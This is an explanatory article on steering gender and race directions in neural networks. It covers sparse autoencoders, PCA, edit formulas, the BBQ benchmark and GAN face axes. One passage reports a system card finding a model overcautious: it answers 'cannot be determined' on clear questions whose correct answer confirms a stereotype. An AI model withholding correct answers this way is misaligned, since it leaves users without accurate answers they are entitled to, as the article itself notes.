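# Steering AI models along gender and race features found without labels

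## How a demographic axis is found, edited and tested

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into lists of numbers, passes those lists through a series of layers, and computes its output from the last layer. Chatbots, image generators, and many programs that screen job or loan applications work this way. Nobody assigns the numbers a meaning in advance, but researchers have found that some patterns in them vary regularly with human concepts, including the gender or race of a person in the input. Researchers can also change the numbers while the network runs, which they call steering. Some hope to make a model less biased, and others want to learn what it associates with a group of people.

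A demographic axis is a direction in a model's internal activity along which inputs differ by gender, race or another protected attribute. Some researchers compute the axis from examples already sorted by group. Others use a method without group labels, then notice that one of the directions it finds tracks gender or race. Finding an axis without labels can reveal associations that nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't establish exactly what the axis contains, which matters when someone edits it.

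### Activations and directions

An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces. A language model produces one for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer, and it typically holds thousands of numbers, but two are enough to explain the geometry. The activation (4, 1) is a point on graph paper, four units across and one unit up, and a direction is an arrow of length one on the same paper. Multiplying the matching numbers of an activation h and a direction u, then adding the products, gives h·u. This measures how far h extends along u and is called the activation's position on that axis. On the axis (1, 0), the activation (4, 1) has position 4 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 4.

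Steering assumes that a model can represent a concept as a direction in its activations. If changing the person in a sentence from a woman to a man shifts the activations at some layer by roughly the same vector, whatever the rest of the sentence is about, that vector carries gender information at that layer. Moving an activation along it should then change what later layers compute about the person. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) bases its correction for biased hiring decisions on this idea. Treating a concept as a single direction is a simplification. *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) assumes that one dimension is enough for gender, while acknowledging that the concept is contested and has many facets. A line between two group averages can represent a nonbinary person only as a point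 somewhere on that line.

Researchers usually compute such an axis by sorting inputs into two groups by label, averaging each group's activations, and subtracting one average from the other. If the averages are (4, 1) and (2, 1), the difference is (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length one. The result is a labelled direction. Cyberey and colleagues describe this difference in means as the most widely used way to obtain a steering direction.

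### Finding directions without labels

Principal component analysis, a statistical technique much older than neural networks, finds the directions along which a collection of activations spreads out most. The calculation begins by subtracting the average activation μ from each of the N activations, so that the cloud of points surrounds the origin. It then forms the covariance matrix, which records how every pair of coordinates varies together:

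C = (1/N) Σ (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ

The first principal component is the unit vector v that maximizes vᵀCv, the variance of the cloud along v. It is the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to all earlier ones.

If four job applicants produce the activations (4, 1), (2, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 2), the horizontal variance is 1 and the vertical variance is 0.25, so the first principal component is (1, 0). If the horizontal coordinate happens to reflect gender, this component is a gender axis found without labels. But if the vertical coordinates change from 1 and 2 to 0 and 4, the vertical variance rises to 4 and the first component becomes (0, 1). A demographic axis therefore ranks near the top only when group differences account for much of the variation in the data. Principal components must also be perpendicular,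 so if a network stores gender along (1, 0) and professional skill along (0.6, 0.8), principal component analysis cannot return both.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no such restriction. It is a small network, separate from the model under study, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions out of thousands or millions. Each unit is a feature, with a strength on each input and a direction that it adds to the activation. The encoder computes the strengths:

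z = ReLU(E(h − b) + a)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, a and b are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so that a feature is either off or positive. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activation:

ĥ = Dz + b

Every column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the following loss small over a very large number of activations:

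loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all feature strengths times a number λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) uses this version as a baseline for TopK, a variant that keeps only the K largest strengths and sets the others to zero. At 32,768 features, TopK gave a better reconstruction for the same sparsity. *LangFIR* (2026) describes another variant, JumpReLU, which keeps a strength only if it exceeds a learned threshold.

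The loss contains no group labels and doesn't require features to match human concepts. Suppose the decoder contains the gender direction (1, 0) and the skill direction (0.6, 0.8). The activation (4, 1) equals 3.25 times the gender direction plus 1.25 times the skill direction, a perfect reconstruction with a total strength of 4.5. A single feature in the direction of (4, 1) would also reconstruct it perfectly, with a strength of only about 4.12. If many inputs combine gender and skill in those proportions, the loss is lower with one merged feature than with two separate ones. Someone therefore has to check what each feature responds to.

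### Where labels enter

A study can use labels at three stages: learning the directions, picking the demographic one, and choosing the strength of the edit. The word "unsupervised" usually describes only the first stage. Most studies that learn their directions without labels then use labels, word lists or human judgement to pick the demographic one.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, used existing SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models. These SAEs had been trained without any information about race. To find a race feature, they ran hospital discharge summaries through the SAE and recorded each feature's highest strength in each note. They then trained a classifier to predict the patient's recorded race from those values, and took the feature with the largest weight. For later experiments, they added features whose written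 descriptions mentioned race or ethnicity, and removed false positives by hand.

Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on image embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent whole pictures. They tried several ways of ranking its 16,384 features by their relation to gender. A classifier and a comparison of each feature's distribution across men and women, both using labelled photographs, yielded usable features. A ranking that replaced the labels with each image's similarity to a short phrase naming a gender did not pinpoint the relevant ones. Labels therefore helped identify the gender features in this study, even though the SAE had learned its features without them.

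A demographic axis can pick up anything that correlates with the labels in the data used to choose it. In a hospital archive, recorded race correlates with particular diagnoses and with the circumstances in which patients arrived, so a feature that predicts race well may also respond to those. Pairs of inputs that differ only in race or gender reduce this problem. *SteerRM* (2026), a method for correcting models that grade other models' answers, uses pairs of responses that differ in format or style to identify the features it suppresses. Race and gender are harder to isolate than formatting, for reasons that also affect the tests described below.

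The choice of steering strength deserves more attention than it gets. Ahsan and Wallace tested a range of strengths on 100 notes and measured the effect on a separate 500. They scored each strength by dividing the share of "Yes" answers to whether a patient might become belligerent by a measure of how unnatural the text had become, so they were selecting partly for the effect they later reported. The result can show that the feature influences the answer, but the size of the effect is not an estimate of how much race influences the model in ordinary use.

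| Study | Learning the directions | Picking the axis | Choosing the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahsan and Wallace | SAE, no race labels | Recorded race; later, descriptions checked by hand | Tuned on 100 notes for adding; zero for removal |
| Bărbălau and colleagues | SAE, no gender labels | Photographs labelled by gender | Whole component removed |
| Cyberey and colleagues | Word lists and the model's own predictions | Separate prompts, scored the same way, select the layer | Whole component removed |
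| Karvonen and Marks | Race and gender labels | No search needed | Midpoint between labelled group averages |

Cyberey and colleagues' method is hard to classify as labelled or unlabelled. They sort prompts by whether the model gives more probability to a list of female words or a list of male ones. No one labels the prompts, but the word lists determine what counts as gender.

### The four edits

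All the common edits move an activation along an axis, but they differ in how far they move it. In the formulas below, h is the original activation, h′ is the edited one, and u is a vector of length one along that axis.

Adding a direction shifts every activation by the same amount c:

h′ = h + c·u

A positive c pushes towards one group and a negative c towards the other. This edit suits experiments on what a model associates with a group. It works poorly for making two groups look alike, because both move by the same distance and the gap between them stays the same.

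Zeroing a feature removes whatever one SAE feature contributed. If the feature has strength f on this input and direction d in the decoder, then

h′ = h − f·d

Ahsan and Wallace instead set the feature's strength to zero and replace the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction. This also discards whatever the SAE failed to reproduce, so it can change the output for reasons unrelated to the feature. Zeroing the feature has no effect on inputs where it was already off.

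Projecting a direction out removes the activation's entire position on the axis:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

Ablating a demographic axis sets every input's position on that axis to zero. Researchers also use the word ablation for zeroing a feature, though the two edits can have different results.

The midpoint edit, which papers call affine concept editing, moves every input to the point halfway between the two group averages. If the groups have average positions p and q on the axis, then

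h′ = h − (h·u − m)u, where m = (p + q)/2

The midpoint is preferable to zero because zero is an arbitrary point on the axis. If men average 4 and women 2, an activation at 0 is unlike anything the later layers usually receive. In preliminary trials, Karvonen and Marks found that removing the axis entirely left some models unable to give valid answers, so they used the midpoint in their hiring experiments.

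To find each axis, they average activations over all token positions for each group, subtract one average from the other, divide each coordinate of the difference by that coordinate's standard deviation, and rescale the result to length one. They repeat this at every layer and apply the edit at every token while the model runs. They also correct for race and gender together by subtracting both adjustments from the same activation. This puts the activation at both midpoints if the race and gender axes are perpendicular. Otherwise, each adjustment also shifts the activation along the other axis, so it lands slightly off both midpoints.

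### A worked example

The same problem arises between a demographic axis and any other concept. Let the gender axis be (1, 0) and the skill axis (0.6, 0.8), and suppose a hiring model's later layers rate applicants by their position on the skill axis. An applicant from a group that averages 4 on the gender axis has the activation (4, 1), which gives a skill score of 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. An otherwise identical applicant from the other group, which averages 2, has the activation (2, 1) and a skill score of 2.0. The table gives both applicants' scores after each edit. The feature edit uses the two-feature decoder from the SAE example above, in which the first applicant's gender feature has strength 3.25.

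| Edit | First applicant's activation | First applicant's skill score | Second applicant's skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 1) | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Add 2 along the gender axis | (6, 1) | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Zero the gender feature | (0.75, 1) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Project the gender axis out | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Midpoint edit, to position 3 | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 2.6 |

All three edits changed the skill score, although they were made only along the gender axis. The two axes have a dot product of 0.6, so each unit of movement along the gender axis changes the skill score by 0.6. Adding 2 raises the score by 1.2. Projection moves the activation by −4, which lowers the score by 2.4, and the midpoint edit moves the activation by −1, which lowers the score by 0.6. This overlap between axes is called entanglement, and an unwanted change that results from it is called an off-target effect. If the axes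 were perpendicular, their dot product would be zero and the skill score would not change.

Zeroing the gender feature leaves a gender position of 0.75, because the skill feature points partly along the gender axis. A test may therefore still detect gender after one feature is zeroed.

Projection and the midpoint edit both give the two applicants equal scores, but they lead to different decisions. With an interview cut-off of 2.5, the unedited model accepts the first applicant and rejects the second. The model rejects both after projection and accepts both after the midpoint edit, because projection lowers the pair's average score from 2.6 to 0.8, while the midpoint edit leaves it at 2.6. A test that measured only the gap between the two scores would rate the edits equally good.

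In this example, the direction (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to the skill axis, so projecting it out sets the gender feature to zero without changing the skill scores. The first applicant still scores 3.2 and the second 2.0, so the gap that prompted the edit remains. Gender had affected the decision through its overlap with skill. Whether a change in the skill score counts as damage or as the correction depends on whether the original gap reflected a real difference in skill, which cannot be determined from the geometry.

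The encoder in this small example also detects gender along the direction (0.8, −0.6), whereas the decoder writes gender along (1, 0). An SAE feature therefore has two candidate directions for an edit, one from the encoder and one from the decoder, which can differ. Most researchers use the decoder direction. Bărbălau and colleagues instead build their axis from encoder weights and project it out, and they report better debiasing. In a real SAE, with many more features than dimensions, the encoder does not separate concepts as neatly as it does here.

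Comparisons between edits have another weakness, because a larger edit usually has a larger effect whatever its direction. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the conclusions depend on what researchers hold equal between edits. One test used 12 SAE features in Gemma 2 and sentences with a male or female cue, which the model has to continue with "himself" or "herself". They copied the features' strengths from a male sentence into a female one, or the reverse, and measured the shift in preference between the two words. Then they recomputed the strengths by a different method, keeping the feature directions the same, and checked how closely the two edits agreed.

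On 24 inputs, Zhang and colleagues found an average disagreement of 0.085 when they matched the edits' total size, 0.047 when they matched the overall change in the model's predictions, and 0.012 when they matched size separately at each token. In a grammar test on a Llama model, matching the overall change in predictions worked best instead. The gender sample of 24 inputs is too small to rank the controls, and Zhang and colleagues give no confidence interval for it. These results are still a reason to distrust a claim that one steering method beats another if the paper does not state how it equalised their strength.

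### Matched pairs and template tests

To test whether an edit reduced bias, researchers use matched pairs, which are two inputs that are identical except for a signal of group membership. Karvonen and Marks use résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, a method that economists developed to detect discrimination by human employers. Ahsan and Wallace write "African-American" into one copy of a patient's note and the corresponding word for white patients into the other. Any difference in the model's answers must come from the changed words.

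A difference in a model's output when the name changes may not come from race or gender alone, since a name can also suggest age or class. In some tests, Karvonen and Marks replaced names with college affiliations, pairing historically Black colleges with predominantly white ones in the same cities. They acknowledge that a college also signals prestige and region.

An average can hide the effect of group membership on a model's decisions. Suppose that a model judges 100 pairs of résumés, favouring the first group in 10 pairs and the second group in another 10. The average gap in interview rates is zero, although group membership decided the outcome in 20 pairs. Counting the pairs in which the decision changes reveals this effect. In one test of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, where the average did show a gap, Karvonen and Marks also examined the 63 résumés on which the decision changed with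 the demographic signal.

Some studies measure the difference between the model's internal scores for "Yes" and "No", which can reveal an influence too small to change any decision. An edit may therefore shrink this difference without changing any decisions.

A template test fills names, pronouns or group words into fixed sentences or forms. Templates make it easy to produce thousands of matched pairs, but the pairs resemble each other and may not resemble anything the model handles in actual use. Karvonen and Marks found that anti-bias instructions that had worked on simple prompts stopped working once they added a company description and a demand for selectivity. Similarly, a steering axis derived from templates may work on those templates but fail on full documents, so the informative test is whether an edit built on one dataset or prompt format transfers to another.

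### The BBQ benchmark

Several steering studies measure bias with BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote by hand from documented stereotypes. Its 58,492 multiple-choice questions come from 325 templates and cover nine categories (including age, disability, gender and race) and two combinations of categories. Each question offers two people and some version of "unknown" as answers.

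In one template, a girl and a boy stay behind after a mathematics class to talk to the teacher. In the ambiguous version, the text ends there and the question is who is bad at maths, so the only correct answer is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds that one of them found the class too easy and the other was afraid of failing, so the text supplies the answer. Each version also comes with the opposite question, who is good at maths. Without it, a model's tendency to answer "the girl" to everything would look like a stereotype about girls and maths. For similar reasons, the benchmark also swaps the group words and the order in which the people appear.

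The bias score for clear questions is

clear score = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ answers that name a person) − 1

An answer counts as stereotyped if it agrees with the stereotype, even when it is correct. Since the correct answers agree with the stereotype exactly half the time, a perfect model scores 0. A model whose answers always follow the stereotype scores 1, or 100%, and one that always goes against it scores −1. For ambiguous questions the benchmark applies the same formula to the ambiguous answers and then scales the result by the error rate:

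ambiguous score = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ answers that name a person) − 1]

Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 ambiguous questions and names a person in the other 20, following the stereotype in 15 of them. The part in brackets is 0.5, the error rate is 0.2, and the score is 0.10. A model that named someone 80 times and followed the stereotype in 60 of them would follow it at the same rate, but its score would be 0.40 because its error rate would be 0.8.

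Papers have to report accuracy and the bias score together. A model that names a person at random in every ambiguous case gets a bias score near zero, but its accuracy is also zero. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to the Philippines, explains that low accuracy on clear questions does not show whether the mistakes were biased. Steering could also produce a model that answers "unknown" to everything. Such a model would score perfectly on the ambiguous questions and fail all the clear ones, so a paper that reported only the ambiguous results would present it as a complete success.

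The models that Parrish and colleagues tested in 2021 answered at most 67.5% of the ambiguous questions correctly, and up to 77% of their errors followed the stereotype. Current models have little room to improve on these questions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, and its *System Card* (2026) reports 100% accuracy and a bias score of 0.02% on ambiguous questions. On clear questions, accuracy was only 81.6% and the bias score was −2.00%.

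Anthropic attributes the negative score to excessive caution. The model was slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the correct answer would confirm a stereotype. For example, suppose a model is asked 100 clear questions, half of which have stereotyped correct answers. If it declines 10 of that half and 6 of the other half, and answers the rest correctly, it names a person 84 times and agrees with the stereotype 40 times, which gives a score of about −5%. An edit that pushes a model further in this direction makes it less useful without making it fairer, and this can be detected only on the clear questions.

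Parrish and colleagues warn against reading a BBQ score near zero as proof that a model is unbiased. Most categories have 25 templates, the stereotypes come from the English-speaking United States, and the questions are very short, so a good result is weak evidence about how a model treats a three-page medical note.

### Equal outcomes and unchanged answers

These tests reflect two different ideas of what a fair model would do. Demographic parity requires the model to approve, hire or diagnose the same proportion of each group. The other idea requires the model's answer to stay the same when only the person's group changes, which matched pairs measure.

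A model can meet either requirement and violate the other. Suppose a job requires a licence held by 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another. A model that accepts exactly the licence holders gives the same answer when the group on an application is swapped, but it accepts 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. A model that accepts 50 applicants from each group has equal rates, but it must reject licensed applicants from the first group and accept unlicensed ones from the second, so for some people the answer depends on their group.

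The appropriate requirement depends on the task. Ahsan and Wallace reject demographic parity for their clinical work because some conditions are more common in some populations, and a model that equalised its diagnoses could overlook relevant facts about a patient. They ask only that race not affect the answer where it is irrelevant. Bărbălau and colleagues work on image search and compare the gender mix of the retrieved images with that of the whole collection, which is closer to parity. An edit that succeeds by one of these measures may not succeed by the other.

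In the worked example, the midpoint edit gave two matched applicants the same score, so it met the requirement of an unchanged answer. But the groups' average scores would still differ if the groups also differed on the vertical coordinate. With group averages of 1 and 2 on that coordinate, the average skill scores after the edit would be 2.6 and 3.4. Whether this gap is legitimate depends on what the coordinate represents, which might be experience or a second trace of group membership, such as the name of a college, that the chosen axis missed.

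## Image generators: gender and race axes in faces and text-to-image models

In 2020, researchers began to move computer-generated faces along gender axes they had found without labels. The side effects of such an edit are often visible in the pictures, for example if a face also ages as it becomes more masculine. Similar side effects in a chatbot may show up only in a dedicated test.

The faces came from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. After training, the generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, into a picture. A small change in the latent vector usually makes a small change in the face, so researchers can steer a generator by moving the vector along a direction in latent space, the space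 of all such vectors. StyleGAN2, the generator in several of the studies below, first converts the random vector z into an intermediate vector w of 512 numbers, then feeds w to each of its layers. Its face version was trained on portrait photographs from Flickr.

### Three ways to find axes in a face generator

In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) applied principal component analysis to these intermediate vectors, w, which they computed from a million random vectors z. To edit a face, a user moves a slider that adds a multiple of one component to w. The user watches how the face changes and names the component. In StyleGAN2, the first component controlled gender fairly cleanly, while the second mixed gender with head rotation. Applying the second component only to the first three layers rotated the head with less change in gender, so the user chooses both the component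 and the layers by eye.

The gender axis also reflected patterns in the training photographs. At the male extreme, the generator seemed to place the person in front of a microphone, and at the female extreme it produced a more frontal portrait. The effect of some edits depended on the face. A makeup edit worked on female faces but had little or no effect on male ones, and the "masculine" and "child" edits each worked separately but failed when combined. Härkönen and colleagues call these failures "disallowed combinations".

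Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, dispensed with sampling and read the directions from the generator's weights. Their method, SeFa, uses the first step of the generator, which multiplies the latent vector by a matrix of weights A and adds an offset b:

y = Az + b

Moving z a distance α along a unit direction n changes y by αAn, whatever the starting face. SeFa looks for the n that makes ‖An‖² as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero, with the length of n fixed at one, gives

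AᵀAn = λn

SeFa's directions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA, ordered from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. If A doubles the horizontal coordinate and leaves the vertical one unchanged, the first direction is (1, 0). *OptGAN* (2022) argues that SeFa is approximately principal component analysis (PCA) of the weights, whereas GANSpace is PCA of the latent vectors. Neither ranking accounts for how many attributes vary along a direction.

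To test SeFa, Shen and Zhou moved 2,000 faces along each axis and measured the change in each attribute with a classifier. The generator was an older GAN trained on photographs of celebrities. SeFa's gender axis raised the gender score by 0.55 and the age score by 0.46. InterFaceGAN's gender direction, which was found using labels, raised them by 0.59 and 0.20. Shen and Zhou say the difference arises because attributes are correlated in the training photographs and labels help to separate them.

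Even with labels, InterFaceGAN's glasses direction changed the gender score (by 0.37) more than the glasses score (by 0.24). SeFa found no distinct glasses direction, and Shen and Zhou list the same scores for glasses as for gender. They explain that glasses change too little of the picture to rank highly.

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, trained a set of directions together with a second network, the reconstructor. At each training step, they pick a direction k and a distance ε at random and generate a picture before and after the move. The reconstructor has to work out k and ε from the two pictures. Training adjusts both the directions and the reconstructor to reduce

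loss = error in identifying k + 0.25 × error in estimating ε

The training loss favours directions whose effects are easy to tell apart. On celebrity faces, the reconstructor identified 90% of the learned directions correctly, against 60% for random ones. But when eleven people judged whether each direction consistently changed a single, easily described attribute, the learned directions averaged 0.30 and random directions 0.29. A direction that makes every face both older and more masculine is easy to recognise, so the loss does not penalise combining the two changes.

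Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, confirmed that GANSpace's edits can be highly entangled. They reduced the entanglement by switching to independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the positions are statistically independent, not just uncorrelated. Independence alone does not prevent entanglement, because one position can still control both gender and age in the picture. Härkönen and colleagues had measured the positions on StyleGAN2's principal components and found them very nearly independent already.

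### How cleanly the axes separate gender and race

Vali and Bäckström (2024), in *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization*, compared their own method with GANSpace and SeFa. Vector quantization summarises a cloud of points by a limited number of representative points. Their variant arranges these points in a sequence, so that the line from each one to the next also runs through the cloud, and treats each line as a candidate axis. With four points in StyleGAN2's latent space, moving along the three lines in order turned the head one way, changed the face's gender, and turned the head back. A person still has to look at the pictures to name what each line changes.

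To score an axis, Vali and Bäckström started from 1,000 random faces and moved each one 20 steps in each direction along the axis, which gave 41 pictures per face. They used existing classifiers to rate every picture for gender, age, race, smiling and three angles of the head. They then computed the correlation between the step number and each rating, and divided each correlation by the total so that the seven values for an axis add up to about one. The table leaves out the head angles.

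| Axis | Method | Gender | Age | Race | Smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | GANSpace | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Gender | SeFa | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gender | Vector quantization | 0.87 | 0.003 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Race | SeFa | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Race | Vector quantization | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

GANSpace's gender axis scores 0.63 for gender, 0.12 for age and 0.13 for race. Each score is one attribute's share of the summed correlations with all seven attributes, not an ordinary correlation coefficient. For example, a raw correlation of 0.90 with gender and raw correlations with the other six attributes adding up to 0.53 would give a gender score of 0.90 ÷ 1.43 = 0.63. Correlation also ignores the size of a change. An axis that steadily aged a face by two years over the 41 pictures would get the same age correlation as one that aged it by forty.

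The race axes mix in other attributes much more than the gender axes do. SeFa's race axis correlates almost as strongly with smiling (0.34) as with race (0.37), so using it to test whether a system treats races differently would also test the effect of a smile. GANSpace had no race axis in this comparison, but race accounted for 0.40 of the total on its hair-colour axis. On its smile axis, smiling accounted for only 0.005, compared with 0.53 for age and 0.36 for race. Either the axis is misnamed or the smile classifier failed to detect what the person who named it had seen.

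Classifier errors could affect all of these scores. Vali and Bäckström took their gender, age and race ratings from a classifier called FairFace. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained their own gender classifier on the FairFace photographs and found that it made more mistakes on women with short hair. If the FairFace classifier has the same weakness, it may record a change of hairstyle as a change of gender.

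Vali and Bäckström consider human judgement the best way to compare axes. They asked 20 people to rank the methods on how convincingly each made the desired change while keeping the rest of the face fixed. Their method clearly won for race and was about level with SeFa for gender. However, they examined only the first 25 SeFa directions, while their own race axis came from a curve with 4,096 points. A larger pool is more likely to contain a clean axis by chance.

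Large edits make the face look like a different person. A face-recognition network scored the similarity between the original and edited faces on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.85 after small moves along GANSpace's gender axis and 0.078 after the largest. Along SeFa's race axis, it fell from 0.93 to 0.22. Some drop is unavoidable when gender or race changes, but faces this different don't make a good matched pair.

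### Orthogonalizing axes and balancing the sample

One remedy is to orthogonalize the axes, which means subtracting from each axis its overlap with the others. Suppose gender lies along (1, 0) and hair length along (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 0.6 × (1, 0) from the hair axis leaves (0, 0.8), or (0, 1) at length one. Moving along the new axis doesn't change the position on the gender axis, but each step of length one changes the position on the original hair axis by 0.8 instead of 1.

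Balakrishnan and colleagues used this method to build what they call transects, grids of generated faces in which skin tone, hair length and gender vary while everything else is meant to stay the same. Their axes are labelled directions, which they found by paying people to rate 5,000 generated faces and fitting linear models to the ratings. Shortening the hair at first made faces look more masculine, but this effect largely disappeared after they orthogonalized the axes.

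Other leaks remained. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, even though facial hair was one of the rated attributes. Turning a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman tended to add earrings. Nobody had rated earrings, so there was no earring axis to subtract. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore had people rate all 8,000 finished faces again, and used these ratings instead of the intended values in their analysis. This corrects only for leaks in attributes that someone thought to rate.

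Gender classifiers made the most mistakes on dark-skinned women in photographs of members of parliament, but on the transects skin tone had a negligible effect, while hair length, age and facial hair mattered. Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that hair length, which correlates with skin tone in the parliamentary photographs, probably explains the earlier result. They also point out that a classifier could use earrings as a cue and do unusually well on dark-skinned women. The generator's earrings may therefore have hidden some of the bias that the transects were meant to measure.

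GANSpace and SeFa both find axes that are perpendicular by construction, but moving along one axis can still change several attributes at once. If two attributes share one direction, as gender and glasses appear to in SeFa, subtracting one attribute's axis from the other's leaves no direction to edit along.

The other remedy changes the sample from which researchers compute a labelled direction. Suppose that 80% of the men in a sample are old and 20% of the women are. The difference between the two group averages is then

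gender direction + (0.8 − 0.2) × age direction

so moving a face towards "male" also ages it. If half of each group is old, the age term disappears.

Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls*, generated a million faces with the older celebrity GAN and labelled them with a classifier. They then selected 1,000 in which the 16 combinations of gender, age, glasses and smiling were about equally common. The table gives the change in score, ignoring its sign, when they moved 2,000 faces a fixed distance along each axis.

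| Method | Gender axis: gender | Gender axis: age | Glasses axis: glasses | Glasses axis: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| InterFaceGAN, orthogonalized | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Balanced sample | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.07 |

Both remedies removed most of the leak but somewhat weakened the intended effect. Balancing did slightly better on glasses, and orthogonalizing did slightly better on gender. The axes from the balanced sample were also nearly perpendicular, although the method didn't require it. Doubinsky and colleagues suggest that separate controls may need perpendicular axes, which would explain why orthogonalizing works as well as it does.

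Balancing fails when some combinations are too rare. At a sample size of 10,000, Doubinsky and colleagues ran out of faces for many combinations, and the entanglement increased. Repeating the rare faces limited this increase. Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of combinations, so ten attributes give 1,024. The imbalance can be severe even with common attributes. For *GANalyzer*, Fard, Mahoor and colleagues (2023) generated about 100,000 faces with the later StyleGAN3. Their classifiers labelled more than 77% as happy, about 2% as happy and Black, and under 1% as angry women.

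Using the same classifier to label the sample and score the result can also hide the classifier's errors. If it often misclassifies older women as men, the resulting gender axis will partly encode age, and the classifier will count some of the change in apparent age as a change in gender. Balakrishnan and colleagues used human raters partly to avoid this problem.

Both remedies change only the axis, so the generator will still produce mostly smiling faces. A cleaner makeup axis may still have no effect on a man's face if the training photographs contained few men wearing makeup. Applying either remedy to a label-free axis also requires labels again, because someone has to decide which other attributes to keep fixed and identify them.

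### A sparse autoencoder for occupation prompts

Stable Diffusion turns a written prompt into activations using a text encoder based on CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. A diffusion network then starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by those activations. Editing the text encoder can therefore change the person in the picture without changing the diffusion network.

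Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained SAEs on the text encoder's second-to-last layer. They used 257,478 short biographies of people in 28 occupations, with each person's gender inferred from pronouns. The SAE training did not use the gender labels, but the next step did. For each occupation, Wu and colleagues averaged the feature strengths over the men's biographies (m) and over the women's (f). They then shifted the activation h at the occupation word in a prompt:

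h′ = h + γD(m − f)

D is the SAE's decoder and γ is a small negative number. The edit shifts every feature whose average strength differs between men and women, rather than setting a few selected gender features to zero.

The SAE may contribute little to this direction. Since the decoder is linear, D(m − f) is the average reconstruction for men minus the average reconstruction for women. If the SAE reconstructs activations well, D(m − f) is close to the difference in mean activations, which can be computed without an SAE. Wu and colleagues compare their method with three other debiasing techniques but not with the difference in means.

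When γ is negative, the formula shifts every occupation, including nurses, towards the female average. This could help where a model mostly generates men, but could worsen the imbalance where it already generates mostly women.

Wu and colleagues tested four Stable Diffusion models released in 2022 or 2023. They generated ten pictures for each of 83 occupations with the prompt "a photo of a person who works as" followed by the occupation, and used another model, BLIP-2, to classify whether the person looked male or female. For each occupation, they measured the share of pictures showing whichever gender appeared more often, then averaged these shares across all occupations. If a model chose gender at random with equal odds, the average would be about 62%, because ten pictures often wouldn't split evenly. They don't report the ratio of men to women before and after the edit.

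On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share fell from 85.18% to 83.49%, a difference of 14 pictures out of 830. After the edit, it was 81.93% on version 1.5 and 82.53% on version 2.1, so all three models remained far from balance.

A control experiment makes even these small gains hard to attribute to gender. Wu and colleagues replaced the difference between men and women with the average of the two, which describes the occupation and contains no deliberate contrast between genders. With the average, the majority share was 81.52% on version 1.5, slightly lower than with the gender direction, and 82.77% on version 2.1, slightly higher. The gender direction did better on version 1.4 by 1.45 percentage points. They prefer the gender direction because the average caused more errors when a prompt specified a man or a woman.

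Such errors are a useful check on side effects, since a model that ignored the word "woman" could also appear less stereotyped. On version 1.4, the SAE method reduced the share of pictures with the wrong gender from 0.84% to 0.06% for prompts that specified one. On the same model, a competing method, Prompt Debias, produced the wrong gender for 99.64% of prompts that asked for a woman. On version 2.1, Prompt Debias brought the majority share down to 76.57%, lower than the SAE method did, but it produced the wrong gender for 11.39% of prompts that specified one.

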